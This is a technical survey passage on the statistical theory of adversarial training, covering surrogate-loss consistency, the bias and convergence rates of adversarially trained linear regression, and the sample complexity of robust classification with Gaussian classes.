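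For the logistic loss, the constant is 20 at c = 0.25, 130 at c = 0.1 and about 52,000 at c = 0.005. Near-ties make the constant very large but do not change the exponent of n. Frank also gives an example in which p stays away from one half in the clean data but the adversarial Bayes classifier is still not unique, so a gap in the clean data does not guarantee a gap after the attack.

Without such a gap, Frank's bound depends on how much of the attacked data has p close to one half. For two equally likely normal classes with means at most √2 standard deviations apart and ε below half that distance, the probability that p is within z of one half is at most proportional to z. The table shows the resulting rates when the excess surrogate risk is of order 1/√n.

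| Setting | Logistic | Hinge | ρ-margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, any distribution | n^(−1/4) | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) |
| Attack, p at least c from one half | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/2) |
| Attack, the normal classes above | n^(−1/8)·√log n | n^(−1/4)·√log n | n^(−1/2) |
| Attack, any distribution | No guarantee | No guarantee | n^(−1/2) |

These are upper bounds, and Frank leaves open whether they are the best possible. A calculation for one example with normal distributions shows that much of the slowdown is real. The means are −0.5 and 0.5, the standard deviation is 1 and ε = 0.25. The best score for the adversarial logistic risk is x/2, which has an adversarial error of 0.401. We then replace the scores between −w and w with tiny scores of the wrong sign.

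| w | Excess adversarial logistic risk | Excess adversarial error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.000064 | 0.079 |
| 0.1 | 0.000008 | 0.039 |

Halving w halves the excess error but divides the excess surrogate risk by eight. The excess error is so proportional to the cube root of the excess surrogate risk, and an excess surrogate risk of order 1/√n cannot guarantee a rate better than n^(−1/6) for the excess error. For the hinge loss, halving w gives a square root instead, which matches the n^(−1/4) rate in the table up to the logarithm.

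Without an attack, the wrong signs would do much less harm, because both labels are almost equally likely near the boundary and the excess error would fall like w². Under attack, the wrong signs also let the attacker fool the classifier on examples that would otherwise be safe.

This limits what one can conclude from the surrogate risk alone, but it does not show that adversarial training finds such functions. A linear classifier cannot represent one, because its score changes sign at most once along any line, while the modified score changes sign three times.

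### Does the failure occur on realistic data?

Exact ties are unlikely in real data, since they require the two classes to balance perfectly over a whole region after the attack, and Frank reasonably calls the original counterexample atypical. But a finite sample isn't enough to tell an exact tie from a near one. If positive examples make up 50.5% of the data in the counterexample, the logistic loss becomes adversarially consistent. The functions f_k still come within about 0.00005 of the lowest adversarial logistic risk, yet their adversarial error is 1, while the lowest possible is 0.495. A guarantee that the excess risk is at most 1/√n would not rule them out unless n were at least 400 million.

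The share of near-ties therefore matters more than whether the loss is formally consistent. Ties can be common only if the lowest adversarial error is high, because each tie adds one half to the expected number of errors. If people can still label 97% of attacked photographs correctly, the lowest adversarial error is at most 3%, and ties make up at most 6% of the attacked data. A convex loss would then lead to an adversarial error of at most 6% in the limit, if training reaches the minimum over all functions. This bound is much weaker when labels are noisy or the attack radius is large.

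We can also use a trained model's adversarial logistic risk to check its adversarial error. The robust logistic loss is at least log 2 whenever an attack succeeds, so the adversarial error is at most the adversarial logistic risk divided by log 2. For any distribution, a model with an adversarial logistic risk of 0.1 therefore has an adversarial error of at most about 14%. The functions in the counterexample have a risk close to log 2, so the bound on their error is close to 1.

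It is harder to tell in advance which distributions are safe. Frank describes one for which the Bayes classifier is unique but the adversarial Bayes classifier is not, at any positive radius, and there is no general method for checking uniqueness in more than one dimension. The ρ-margin loss doesn't require uniqueness, but it is flat for negative margins, so examples whose worst-case margin is well below zero contribute no gradient. For linear models, it also lacks the convexity that lets a solver find the global minimum. Neural network training is non-convex with any of these losses, so the flat region is the main drawback there.

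## Adversarially trained linear regression: bias, limit distribution and rates

Linear regression avoids the trouble with surrogate losses because squared error is convex and is usually the quantity of interest. The worst-case squared error also has an exact formula, so we can work out where the adversarially trained estimate converges, how fast it converges and how it varies from sample to sample.

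### The robust squared loss

A linear model with parameters θ predicts θ·x. As in linear classification, an attack of radius ε can move this prediction by up to ε‖θ‖ in either direction, where the dual norm ‖θ‖ is ‖θ‖₁ for a maximum-norm attack and ‖θ‖₂ for a Euclidean one. The worst perturbation pushes the prediction further from y and adds exactly ε‖θ‖ to the absolute error, so the robust loss is

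(|y − θ·x| + ε‖θ‖)²

Let Q be the mean squared residual on the sample and A the mean absolute residual. Expanding the square gives the last two rows of the table, where λ is the penalty weight of the older methods.

| Method | Objective |
|---|---|
| Ridge regression | Q + λ‖θ‖₂² |
| Lasso | Q + λ‖θ‖₁ |
| Square-root lasso, squared | Q + 2λ‖θ‖₁√Q + λ²‖θ‖₁² |
| Adversarial training, maximum norm | Q + 2ε‖θ‖₁A + ε²‖θ‖₁² |
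| Adversarial training, Euclidean norm | Q + 2ε‖θ‖₂A + ε²‖θ‖₂² |

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, compared these methods on data from 442 diabetes patients with ten predictors. As they varied the radius and the penalty, the coefficients from maximum-norm adversarial training were almost indistinguishable from the lasso's. The reason is clear in the case where the inputs have mean zero and every residual is positive. A then equals the mean of y whatever θ is, so the adversarial penalty depends on θ only through ‖θ‖₁, as the lasso's does.

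The square-root lasso minimises √Q + λ‖θ‖₁, and squaring this does not change the minimiser. The squared objective is the same as that of maximum-norm adversarial training, except that it has √Q in place of A. For normal residuals, A is about 80% of √Q. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) shows that both methods belong to one family, in which the attacker may move example i by up to tᵢ, provided that the average of tᵢᵖ is at most εᵖ. As p tends to infinity, the limit becomes ε for every example, which gives adversarial training. At p = 2, the attacker does the most damage by making tᵢ proportional to the size of the residual, which gives the square-root lasso. For two residuals of 3 and 1, with ε = ‖θ‖ = 1, setting both tᵢ to 1 gives an average loss of 10, and setting them to 1.34 and 0.45 gives 10.5.

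Euclidean adversarial training resembles ridge regression, but a large enough radius sets every coefficient to exactly zero. Ribeiro and colleagues show that this happens if and only if

ε ≥ ‖Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ‖ / Σᵢ|yᵢ|

with the attack norm in the numerator. Close to θ = 0, both the gain from fitting the data and the loss from the attack are proportional to the size of θ, so one can cancel the other. Ridge regression's penalty is quadratic and too small near zero to cancel the gain.

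### Where the estimate converges

Suppose y = x + noise, where the input and the noise are independent standard normal variables, and ε = 0.1. For a slope θ ≥ 0 the residual is (1 − θ)x plus the noise, which is normal with variance s² = (1 − θ)² + 1. Its mean absolute value is s√(2/π), about 0.80s, so the adversarial risk is

s² + 2εθs√(2/π) + ε²θ²

The adversarial risk is lowest near θ = 0.917. Adversarial training converges to that slope, so it is consistent for the robust optimum but biased for the true slope of 1. The sampling error is roughly 1/√n. At n = 100 it is about 0.1, which makes the bias of 0.083 hard to detect, but at n = 10,000 the bias is about eight times the sampling error.

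| ε | Best slope under attack | Its clean risk | Its adversarial risk | Adversarial risk of slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.917 | 1.007 | 1.162 | 1.170 |
| 0.5 | 0.517 | 1.233 | 1.758 | 2.048 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3.246 |

The best slope reaches zero at ε = 0.886, the population version of the threshold above.

The bias would disappear without the noise. If y equals x exactly, lowering the slope from 1 to 1 − e raises the mean absolute residual from 0 to 0.80e. This adds about 1.6εe to the adversarial risk, while the smaller slope subtracts about 2ε²e, so the best slope stays at 1 for every ε below 0.80. With noise, a small change in slope hardly affects the mean absolute residual, so shrinking the slope lowers the adversarial risk.

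The absolute bias depends little on the size of the true slope. With a true slope of 100 and the same noise, the robust optimum at ε = 0.1 is 99.88. By contrast, a ridge penalty that shrinks a slope of 1 to 0.917 would shrink a slope of 100 to 91.7.

Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, derive the best combinations of clean and adversarial risk that any estimator can reach, even with unlimited data and computing power. Because both risks are convex in θ, minimising weighted sums of the two traces out these combinations. In the one-input example at ε = 0.1, slopes from 0.917 to 1 achieve them. Moving from 0.917 to 0.96 removes about three quarters of the excess clean risk and gives up about a quarter of the reduction in adversarial risk. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021), which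 studies a Wasserstein version of the attack, shows that as the correlation between inputs grows, both risks of the estimator with the lowest adversarial risk first rise and later fall.

With several normally distributed inputs, the robust optimum under a Euclidean attack has the form of a ridge estimate, as Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *On the Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training*, show. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs and θ* the true parameter vector, it is

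θ(ε) = (Σ + κI)⁻¹Σθ*

Setting the gradient of the adversarial risk to zero gives the penalty weight:

κ = (0.80ε/q + ε²) / (1 + 0.80εq)

where q is the length of θ(ε) divided by the square root of its clean risk. In the one-input example κ is 0.091, about nine times ε². The weight thus depends on the noise and the true coefficients as well as the radius. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) uses the same ratio q to describe training by stochastic gradient descent, where it determines an effective learning rate and an effective penalty that both change as training proceeds.

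Xing and colleagues also prove that, at a fixed radius, gradient descent reaches θ(ε) if the attack is slightly smoothed and the dimension grows more slowly than √n/log n.

### Limit distributions when the radius shrinks

When the radius of maximum-norm attacks shrinks as ε = η/n^γ, as in Xie and Huo, the estimate converges to the true coefficients at the rates given earlier. Their limit theorem also describes the attack's remaining effect on the estimate in large samples, which is easiest to see for linear regression with independent standard normal inputs and noise of standard deviation σ.

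- If γ is above 1/2, the attack leaves no trace. The error multiplied by √n has the same normal limit as in ordinary least squares.
- If γ is 1/2, each non-zero coefficient has a bias of 0.80ησ/√n towards zero.
- If γ is below 1/2, the bias exceeds the sampling error and slows convergence. The error multiplied by n^γ converges to a constant.

The exact zeros at γ = 1/2 come from a kink in the penalty ‖θ‖₁. Moving a coefficient away from zero adds about 0.80εσ per unit to the loss. The move improves the fit only through a chance correlation between the input and the residuals, which has standard deviation σ/√n. When this correlation is smaller in magnitude than 0.80εσ, the estimate stays at zero. Under a Euclidean attack, the penalty has no such kink as long as some other coefficient is non-zero, so the limit is normal and gives no exact zeros.

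The table follows from this limit. The noise level cancels from all three columns.

| η | Chance that a zero coefficient is estimated as zero | Chance for seven such coefficients at once | Bias of non-zero coefficients, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 2% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 89% | 44% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 98% | 89% | 2.4 |

Xie and Huo conclude that only a radius of order 1/√n gives exact zeros, and that ordinary adversarial training is not selection consistent when the radius is any power of n. Both claims are too strong. With independent inputs and ε = n^(−1/3), the penalty for moving a coefficient away from zero shrinks more slowly than the chance correlation, so the probability of identifying all the zero coefficients tends to one. At n = 10,000, the penalty is 3.7 standard deviations of the correlation. Strong correlations between inputs can prevent this, and with or without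 them, the non-zero coefficients converge only at the rate n^(−1/3) at this radius.

Their adaptive version avoids that compromise. It first computes an ordinary fit θ̂, then trains against an attacker who may move input j by up to ε/|θ̂ⱼ|. If n = 10,000 and ε = n^(−2/3), which is about 0.002, an input with an estimated coefficient of 1 can move by 0.002, and one with an estimate of 0.01 can move by 0.2. For γ between 1/2 and 1, the method is selection consistent and estimates the non-zero coefficients without asymptotic bias. With independent standard normal inputs, the total variance falls from σ²d/n to σ²s/n, where s is the number of non-zero coefficients.

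Selection consistency concerns fixed coefficients and large samples. In the example above, the adaptive method removes every input whose first estimate is below about 0.04 in absolute value. It would remove an input with a true coefficient of 0.02 about 98% of the time.

Xie and Huo set η = 1 and simulated ten inputs, of which three mattered in linear regression and two in logistic regression. The table gives the Euclidean distance between the estimated and true coefficients.

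| Radius | Linear, n = 100 | Linear, n = 1,000 | Logistic, n = 1,000 | Logistic, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n^(−1/3) | 0.567 | 0.242 | 0.122 | 0.092 |
| n^(−1/2) | 0.241 | 0.050 | 0.189 | 0.032 |
| 1/n | 0.090 | 0.030 | 0.316 | 0.082 |
| n^(−2/3), adaptive | 0.161 | 0.025 | 0.181 | 0.014 |

In the linear columns, using ten times as much data reduces the error by a factor of 2.3 for the largest radius and 2.9 for the smallest, close to the theoretical predictions of 2.2 and 3.2. In logistic regression with 1,000 examples, the largest radius gives the lowest error because the true coefficients are only 0.3 and 0.1, so shrinkage removes more noise than it adds bias. The absolute numbers may be unreliable, because at a radius of 1/n, where the attack is negligible, the linear errors are about three times what least squares should give at the stated noise variance of 0.01.

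On California house prices, with 1,500 training examples, the adaptive method had the lowest squared test error of the four, 0.321. With 100 examples it had by far the highest, 0.638, compared with 0.355 for ordinary adversarial training with a radius of 1/√n. A first estimate from so few examples is probably too noisy to set the attacker's budgets.

### Setting the radius without knowing the noise

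The limit theorem keeps the number of inputs fixed. When d may exceed n, theory usually bounds the prediction error on the training inputs instead,

(1/n)‖X(θ̂ − θ*)‖₂²

where X is the matrix with the inputs as rows and θ̂ is now the adversarially trained estimate. This compares predictions with their true means at inputs the learner has already seen, and involves no attack.

Let ξ be the vector of noise values. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that if ε exceeds 3‖Xᵀξ‖∞/‖ξ‖₁, the prediction error under maximum-norm adversarial training is at most

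8ε‖θ*‖₁ (‖ξ‖₁/n + 10ε‖θ*‖₁)

For normal noise and bounded inputs, a radius of order √(log d/n) meets the condition with high probability. The bound is then of order σ‖θ*‖₁√(log d/n), the same order as the lasso's bound without further assumptions.

Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator of the condition, so the required radius does not depend on σ. Choosing the lasso's penalty does require an estimate of σ, because the penalty must exceed 3‖Xᵀξ‖∞/n, which doubles with the noise. In adversarial training the weight on ‖θ‖₁ is 2εA, and the mean absolute residual A adjusts automatically to the noise. The square-root lasso has the same advantage, and Stefansson and colleagues prove it for every p ≥ 2.

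To test this on genetic data from wheat, Ribeiro and colleagues replaced the unknown noise in the condition with random normal numbers. The model trained with the resulting radius predicted about as well as a lasso with a penalty tuned by cross-validation.

### A faster rate for sparse coefficients

If only s coefficients are non-zero, the prediction error can fall like 1/n instead of 1/√n. In 2024 Xie and Huo, in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*, proved this for maximum-norm attacks with more inputs than examples. They assume normal noise and columns of X with length at most √n, and set

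ε = 5.7√(log d/n)

They also need a restricted eigenvalue condition. When d > n, some nonzero changes v to the coefficients leave every prediction on the sample unchanged, because Xv = 0. The condition rules out such changes when they are concentrated on a few coordinates. It requires that, for some constant κ > 0, ‖Xv‖₂ ≥ κ√n‖v‖₂ whenever the absolute values of v's entries outside some set of s coordinates sum to at most three times the sum of those inside. Two identical columns of X violate it, because raising one coefficient and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged.

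With high probability, the prediction error is then at most

384 · (s log d / n) · max { 9(‖ξ‖₁/n)²/κ², 164‖θ*‖₂² }

The lasso achieves the same rate, s log d/n, and no estimator can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor over all coefficient vectors with s non-zero entries. Adversarial training at this radius is therefore minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor when the noise and the true coefficients are bounded.

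The lasso's usual bound is proportional to the noise variance, but the second term here grows with the true coefficients and stays positive when the noise vanishes. The one-input example suggests that this term is an artifact of the proof, since the bias there hardly depended on the slope.

The constants are too large for practical use. With d = 500, s = 8 and uncorrelated inputs, the bound is smaller than the error of predicting zero everywhere only when there are more than three million examples. Xie and Huo's simulations accordingly use a much smaller radius, ε = 1/√n, which is about a fourteenth of the theorem's radius for their 500 inputs and 50 to 400 examples. The prediction error fell roughly like 1/n. The eight non-zero coefficients ranged from 0.1 to 1.05, and at n = 400 their estimates were 0.02 to 0.04 too low. The theorem's radius would be 0.71 at that sample size. For independent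 standard normal inputs, the solution is all zeros above a radius of about 0.7, so training at 0.71 would typically set all or nearly all of the coefficients to zero.

Xie and Huo prove a better bound for inputs that fall into known groups. If the attacker has a separate Euclidean budget for each of L groups, and the non-zero coefficients lie in g groups with m coefficients in total, the factor s log d becomes m + g log L. In their simulation, the eight non-zero coefficients fill two of 125 groups of four, which reduces this factor from 50 to 18. The group version also had lower prediction error.

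Stefansson and colleagues extend the fast rate to every p from 2 to infinity. They simulated ten independent inputs, five of them relevant, for p = 2, 3, 6 and infinity, and the error fell like 1/n for each p. With two correlated inputs chosen to violate the eigenvalue condition, the error fell like 1/√n, again with little difference between values of p.

### Why interpolation destroys consistency

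Adversarial training can also fail completely when d is much larger than n. Xing and colleagues study Euclidean attacks of fixed radius as d/n tends to infinity. In this setting, gradient descent started from zero drives the adversarial training loss towards zero, while the adversarial risk approaches that of a model that always predicts zero.

Their simulation has 20 examples and 1,000 input variables, ten of which have a coefficient of 1, and noise of variance 1. Input vectors in so many dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so a model can fit all 20 responses exactly with a coefficient vector of squared length about 0.22. Attacking this model with ε = 0.1 produces a training loss of about 0.002. On a new input, its predictions are close to zero, so its clean risk is about 10.8, compared with 11 for predicting zero and 1 for the true coefficients.

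A better optimiser would not help. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that, when X has full row rank, the exact minimiser of the adversarial loss is the interpolating model with the smallest ‖θ‖ for every radius up to

1 / (n‖α̂‖∞)

where α̂ maximises α·y subject to ‖Xᵀα‖ ≤ 1 in the attack norm. The lasso and ridge regression interpolate only in the limit as their penalty vanishes. A single example with y = 1 and an input of length 1 shows the difference. If the model predicts a, between 0 and 1, the smallest possible robust loss is (1 − a + εa)². This is lowest at a = 1 for every ε below 1 and at a = 0 for every ε above 1, so the solution jumps from a perfect fit to zero.

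In the simulation with 1,000 inputs, the interpolation threshold is typically about 3. For radii above 1.2, the best linear model under attack has all coefficients equal to zero, even with unlimited data. Adversarial training therefore interpolates at every radius where a useful robust model exists.

The fast rate for sparse coefficients does not contradict this, because it requires a larger radius relative to the interpolation threshold. Under a maximum-norm attack, Xing and colleagues find the same failure for radii of order 1/√d. With n = 100 and d = 100,000, 1/√d is 0.003, while √(log d/n) is 0.34. An interpolating model cannot achieve the fast rate because it reproduces the noise in y, so its prediction error on the training inputs equals the mean squared noise.

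An ℓ₁ penalty prevents the interpolation without changing the radius. Xing and colleagues add λ‖θ‖₁ to the adversarial loss, with λ at least of order √(s log d/n) relative to the standard deviation of y. For uncorrelated normal inputs and sparse true coefficients, the adversarial risk converges to its minimum if λ also tends to zero relative to that standard deviation. The total absolute error of the coefficients is of order λ, measured from the robust optimum θ(ε) rather than the true coefficients.

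This repair works only if θ(ε) is itself sparse, and correlation between inputs can prevent that. If two inputs with variance 1 have correlation 0.5 and only one affects y, with coefficient 1, then at κ = 0.1 the robust optimum is (0.89, 0.05). The irrelevant input receives some weight because spreading weight across both inputs shortens the coefficient vector, which weakens the attack. If the relevant inputs are uncorrelated with the irrelevant ones, the irrelevant inputs keep a coefficient of zero.

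## How many more examples robust linear classification needs

The complexity bounds for linear classifiers do not prove that robustness requires more data, because a fitted classifier may do much better than its bound. The question can be answered for data with two normally distributed classes, because the error of every linear rule then has an exact formula.

### Two normal classes

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is x = yμ + σg. Here μ is the mean of the positive class, σ is the noise level, and g has d independent standard normal coordinates. A linear rule predicts the sign of w·x. Its margin y(w·x) is normal with mean w·μ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, so with Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below t,

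clean error = Φ(−w·μ / (σ‖w‖₂))

A maximum-norm attack lowers every margin by ε‖w‖₁, which gives

adversarial error = Φ(−(w·μ − ε‖w‖₁) / (σ‖w‖₂))

If wⱼ has the same sign as μⱼ, the attack reduces coordinate j's contribution to the mean margin from |wⱼ||μⱼ| to |wⱼ|(|μⱼ| − ε). In effect, the attacker moves both class means towards zero by ε in every coordinate. The best robust rule therefore gives coordinate j a weight of size |μⱼ| − ε, or zero if |μⱼ| is below ε.

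How much of the separation an attack removes depends on how the separation is spread over the coordinates. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) compare two mean vectors of length 6, with σ = 1 and ε = 6/√d, in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*. Both have the same tiny clean error. If all coordinates of μ equal 6/√d, the attack removes the whole separation and no classifier does better than chance. If the first coordinate is 6 and the others are zero, then at d = 3,072 the attack reduces the separation only from 6 to 5.89, and the lowest adversarial error is about two in a billion.

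### Why √d examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, choose a scaling that makes the clean problem easy. The mean vector has length √d, so a typical coordinate has size 1, and the noise level σ is a constant times d^(1/4). Each coordinate is then mostly noise, but the coordinates together separate the classes almost perfectly. They prove that a single example is enough for a clean error of at most 1%, with the weight vector w = yx. To get an adversarial error of at most 1%, they average the yᵢxᵢ and need order ε²√d examples, for ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. For CIFAR-10 images, d = 3,072 and √d is about 55.

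The error formulas explain the difference. Suppose every coordinate of μ is 1 or −1. The average of n examples equals μ plus an estimation error with standard deviation σ/√n in each coordinate. These errors largely cancel in w·μ, which stays close to d. They cannot cancel in ‖w‖₁, which adds up absolute values, so the attacker benefits from every wrongly estimated weight. When the estimation error dominates, ‖w‖₁ is about 0.80dσ/√n, and the mean margin under attack is positive only if

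n > 0.64ε²σ²

Reaching a clean error of 1% takes only about 5.4σ⁴/d examples. If σ² is proportional to √d, this number stays constant as d grows, while the number needed for robust classification grows like √d. The gap appears only at intermediate noise levels. If σ stays constant as d grows, a constant number of examples is enough for both tasks, and if σ² grows like d, both need on the order of d examples.

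The table applies the formulas to d = 3,072 and σ = 4.8, with the lengths of w replaced by their typical values.

| Examples | Clean error | Adversarial error, ε = 0.25 | Adversarial error, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 48% | 99% |
| 2 | 0.06% | 17% | 91% |
| 4 | below 0.001% | 1.6% | 57% |
| 10 | below 0.001% | 0.003% | 4.5% |
| 14 | below 0.001% | below 0.001% | 0.8% |

With one example, the rule classifies 99% of clean inputs correctly but misclassifies 99% of inputs attacked at ε = 0.5. Robust classification needs 5 or 14 examples here rather than 55, because √d describes how the requirement grows with dimension, not the exact multiplier. At a million dimensions, with σ scaled up accordingly, ε = 0.5 takes about 105 examples. The proven constants are less informative. Schmidt and colleagues' detailed result requires 64ε²√d examples, or 222 at ε = 1/4, and covers only σ up to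 d^(1/4)/32, which is 0.23 here. By the formulas, one example is more than enough at that noise level.

### A lower bound for every learner

A better algorithm cannot avoid the growth with √d. Schmidt and colleagues draw μ from a standard normal distribution and prove that every learner, linear or not, has an expected adversarial error of almost one half if n is at most a constant times

ε²√d / log d

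In the proof, the attacker shifts all examples in a class by the same vector. Given the sample, μ is normally distributed around an estimate m, which is n/(σ² + n) times the average of the yᵢxᵢ. A new positive example is then centred at m and a new negative one at −m, with equal covariance. If no coordinate of m exceeds ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract m from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart. Each coordinate of m has standard deviation √(n/(σ² + n)), and the largest of d such coordinates is about √(2 log d) times as big, which is where the logarithm comes from.

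With the noise scaled as in the table and ε = 0.25, this argument shows that any learner with one example has an expected adversarial error of at least 36% in a million dimensions. At d = 3,072, the lower bound is practically zero. The bound is also an average over mean vectors, so it rules out an algorithm that works with few examples for most of them, but not one whose design already favours the right mean.

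### Binary data, where one extra step removes the gap

The lower bound also depends on the normal distribution. Schmidt and colleagues contrast the normal model with a Bernoulli model, in which each coordinate of x is 1 or −1 and agrees with the class pattern with probability 1/2 + τ, where τ is of order d^(−1/4). For d = 3,072 and τ = d^(−1/4), a coordinate agrees 63% of the time.

One example again suffices for clean accuracy. Linear classifiers need about √d examples for robustness, up to a logarithmic factor, when ε is of order τ. No linear classifier is robust once ε exceeds 3τ, which is 0.40 here. But an attack with ε below 1 cannot change the sign of a coordinate that starts at 1 or −1. Replacing each coordinate with its sign therefore recovers the clean input exactly, so the rule learned from one example, applied after this step, keeps its 1% error under attack.

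MNIST images are nearly black and white, so Schmidt and colleagues tested the same idea on them. They replaced the first layer of a convolutional network with fixed thresholding filters. The network then needed significantly fewer training images for robustness. At ε = 0.1, it came close to the best results of 2018 without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, where pixels take many intermediate values, the filters made no significant difference.

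They also trained networks on class-balanced subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. Each larger subset contained the smaller ones, and for each size they kept the best result over several training radii. Reaching a given accuracy under attack took significantly more images than reaching it on clean data. On SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off well before adversarial accuracy did. However, as with Xiao and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results, the comparison doesn't show whether adversarial accuracy was lower because the networks learned more slowly or because the achievable accuracy is lower.

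### A fast rate once the sample is large

Schmidt and colleagues ask when the error falls below 1%. Dan and colleagues instead ask how quickly the excess adversarial risk goes to zero, measured from the lowest adversarial error of any classifier. They allow any covariance matrix Σ and any attack norm. Let z be the permitted shift that brings the class means closest together, with distance measured relative to the noise. The signal left after the attack is

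r = 2√((μ − z)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ − z))

and the lowest adversarial error is Φ(−r/2). Over all such distributions with the same r, bounded away from zero, the minimax excess adversarial risk is of order

exp(−r²/8) · d/n

up to lower-order terms in the exponent. (Dan and colleagues have r²/2 in the abstract of the conference version, but their theorems give r²/8.)

The estimator that attains this rate has three steps.

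1. Estimate μ by the average of the yᵢxᵢ, and Σ by the sample covariance around it.

2. Find the permitted shift ẑ that brings the estimated means closest together. This is a convex quadratic problem.

3. Use the weights ŵ = Σ̂⁻¹(μ̂ − ẑ), where hats mark the estimates.

If the covariance is known to be the identity and the attack is in the maximum norm, this moves each coordinate of the estimated mean towards zero by ε. The method relies on the normal model and does not minimise the empirical adversarial risk, so its guarantee does not apply to adversarial training. In *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, Chen, Cao and Gu study a case closer to practice, in which gradient descent overfits training data that contain flipped labels.

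The excess risk falls like 1/n because the estimates of μ and Σ have errors of order √(d/n), and a small departure from the best weights raises the risk in proportion to its square. The factor exp(−r²/8) reflects how few examples lie close enough to the boundary for a small change in the rule to affect them.

For the lower bound, the attacker shifts the means to μ − z and −(μ − z), as in Schmidt and colleagues' proof, so robust learning is at least as hard as clean learning with those means. The two problems therefore have nearly the same minimax rate when the signal left after the attack equals the signal in the clean problem. Robust learning needs more examples because the attack reduces the signal.

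That loss can greatly increase the number of examples needed. For σ = 1 and a Euclidean attack, dividing the robust rate by the clean one gives a factor of about exp(ε‖μ‖₂ − ε²/2). With ‖μ‖₂ = 3 and ε = 1, this is 12, so reaching the same excess error takes roughly 12 times as much data. Dan and colleagues show that the factor stays bounded when ε is at most of order 1/‖μ‖₂ and can be exponential in d when both the means and the attack are large. But the attack also raises the lowest achievable error, in this example from 0.13% to 2.3%, a factor of 17, so getting within 10% of the lowest error takes no more data than it does without the attack.

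The 1/n rate is compatible with the √d gap because the two results apply to different sample sizes. The estimator with the 1/n rate needs more than d examples to invert the sample covariance matrix. Schmidt and colleagues' learner assumes that the noise is equal in all directions and works with far fewer than d examples. At those sample sizes, two problems with equal signal can need different numbers of examples. For example, at a million dimensions, an attack with ε = 0.5 leaves as much signal as halving the means would, but reaching 1% error takes 105 examples under attack and only about 16 with halved means and no attack.

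Schmidt and colleagues' rule also uses an average of the yᵢxᵢ that converges to μ, which gives the best clean rule but usually not the best robust one. Dan and colleagues simulated this with 50 input coordinates, ε = 0.1, unit noise and a mean of s + 0.1 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in all the others. They used samples of 50 to 12,800 examples, with ten repetitions. Their estimator's excess risk kept falling, while that of the simple average levelled off above zero. By the error formula, that level is 6.4 percentage points for s = 0.5, 4.1 for s = 1 and 0.6 for s = 2.

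### Consistency without a normal model

Outside the normal model, we can return to minimising the empirical adversarial risk directly. Dohmatob (2024), in *Consistent Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, scales the weights so that their dual norm is 1. An attacked example then counts as an error exactly when its clean margin is at most ε. The resulting loss is a step function of the margin, so it has no useful gradient. Dohmatob replaces the step with a smooth curve,

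Q((margin − ε)/h)

where Q falls from 1 to 0, like a reversed sigmoid, and the bandwidth h sets the width of the transition. As n grows, h shrinks to zero.

The main condition limits how many examples can have nearly the same margin. For every linear rule, the probability that the margin lies within δ of any given value must be at most η(δ), where η(δ) tends to zero with δ. This holds whenever the inputs of each class have a density. Smoothing changes the loss noticeably only for margins within a few bandwidths of ε, and the condition makes such examples rare. The remaining error comes from uniform convergence over linear classifiers, whose VC dimension stays of order d under attack. With a small enough bandwidth, the excess over the best linear classifier is at most of order

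√(d log n / n)

for every radius at once. Since this includes ε = 0, where √(d/n) is the best possible rate without further assumptions, no method can improve on it by more than the logarithmic factor. It is much slower than Dan and colleagues' rate. For d = 20 and n = 10,000, √(d log n/n) is 0.14 and d/n is 0.002.

The earlier negative results about surrogate losses don't apply when the bandwidth shrinks, because they concern a loss that stays the same as n grows. Dohmatob illustrates this with two normally distributed classes in two dimensions, whose noise has standard deviation 1 in one direction and 0.1 in the other. The excess adversarial risk went to zero when h shrank, but not when h was fixed at 1. In 20 dimensions, with 100 to 10,000 examples and ten repetitions, the adversarial risk approached the optimum for Euclidean attacks of several strengths, both for normally distributed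 inputs and for inputs with their negative values set to zero.

However, the smoothed risk is harder to minimise because it is not convex and its gradient can change at a rate of order 1/h², which makes training harder as the bandwidth h shrinks. The theorem assumes a global minimum, but the algorithm guarantees only a stationary point. Dohmatob reports that the stationary point was a global minimum in all the experiments.

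### When the dimension grows with the sample

Neither rate predicts the error when n and d are of similar size. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, study the case where n and d grow in proportion. They derive exact limits for the clean and robust accuracy of adversarially trained linear classifiers when each class is normally distributed.

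The simple average of the yᵢxᵢ shows what such a limit looks like. Let σ = 1 and ‖μ‖₂ = 2, with a Euclidean attack of radius 0.5. As n and d grow together, the adversarial error of the rule tends to

Φ(0.5 − 4/√(4 + d/n))

The error is 18% with a quarter as many examples as dimensions, 10% with equally many, and 6.7% with unlimited data. Doubling both n and d leaves the error unchanged, so the excess over 6.7% does not vanish when n and d grow in proportion. An exact limit gives the value of the error, including constants, but only for the assumed distribution.

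### Unlabelled data

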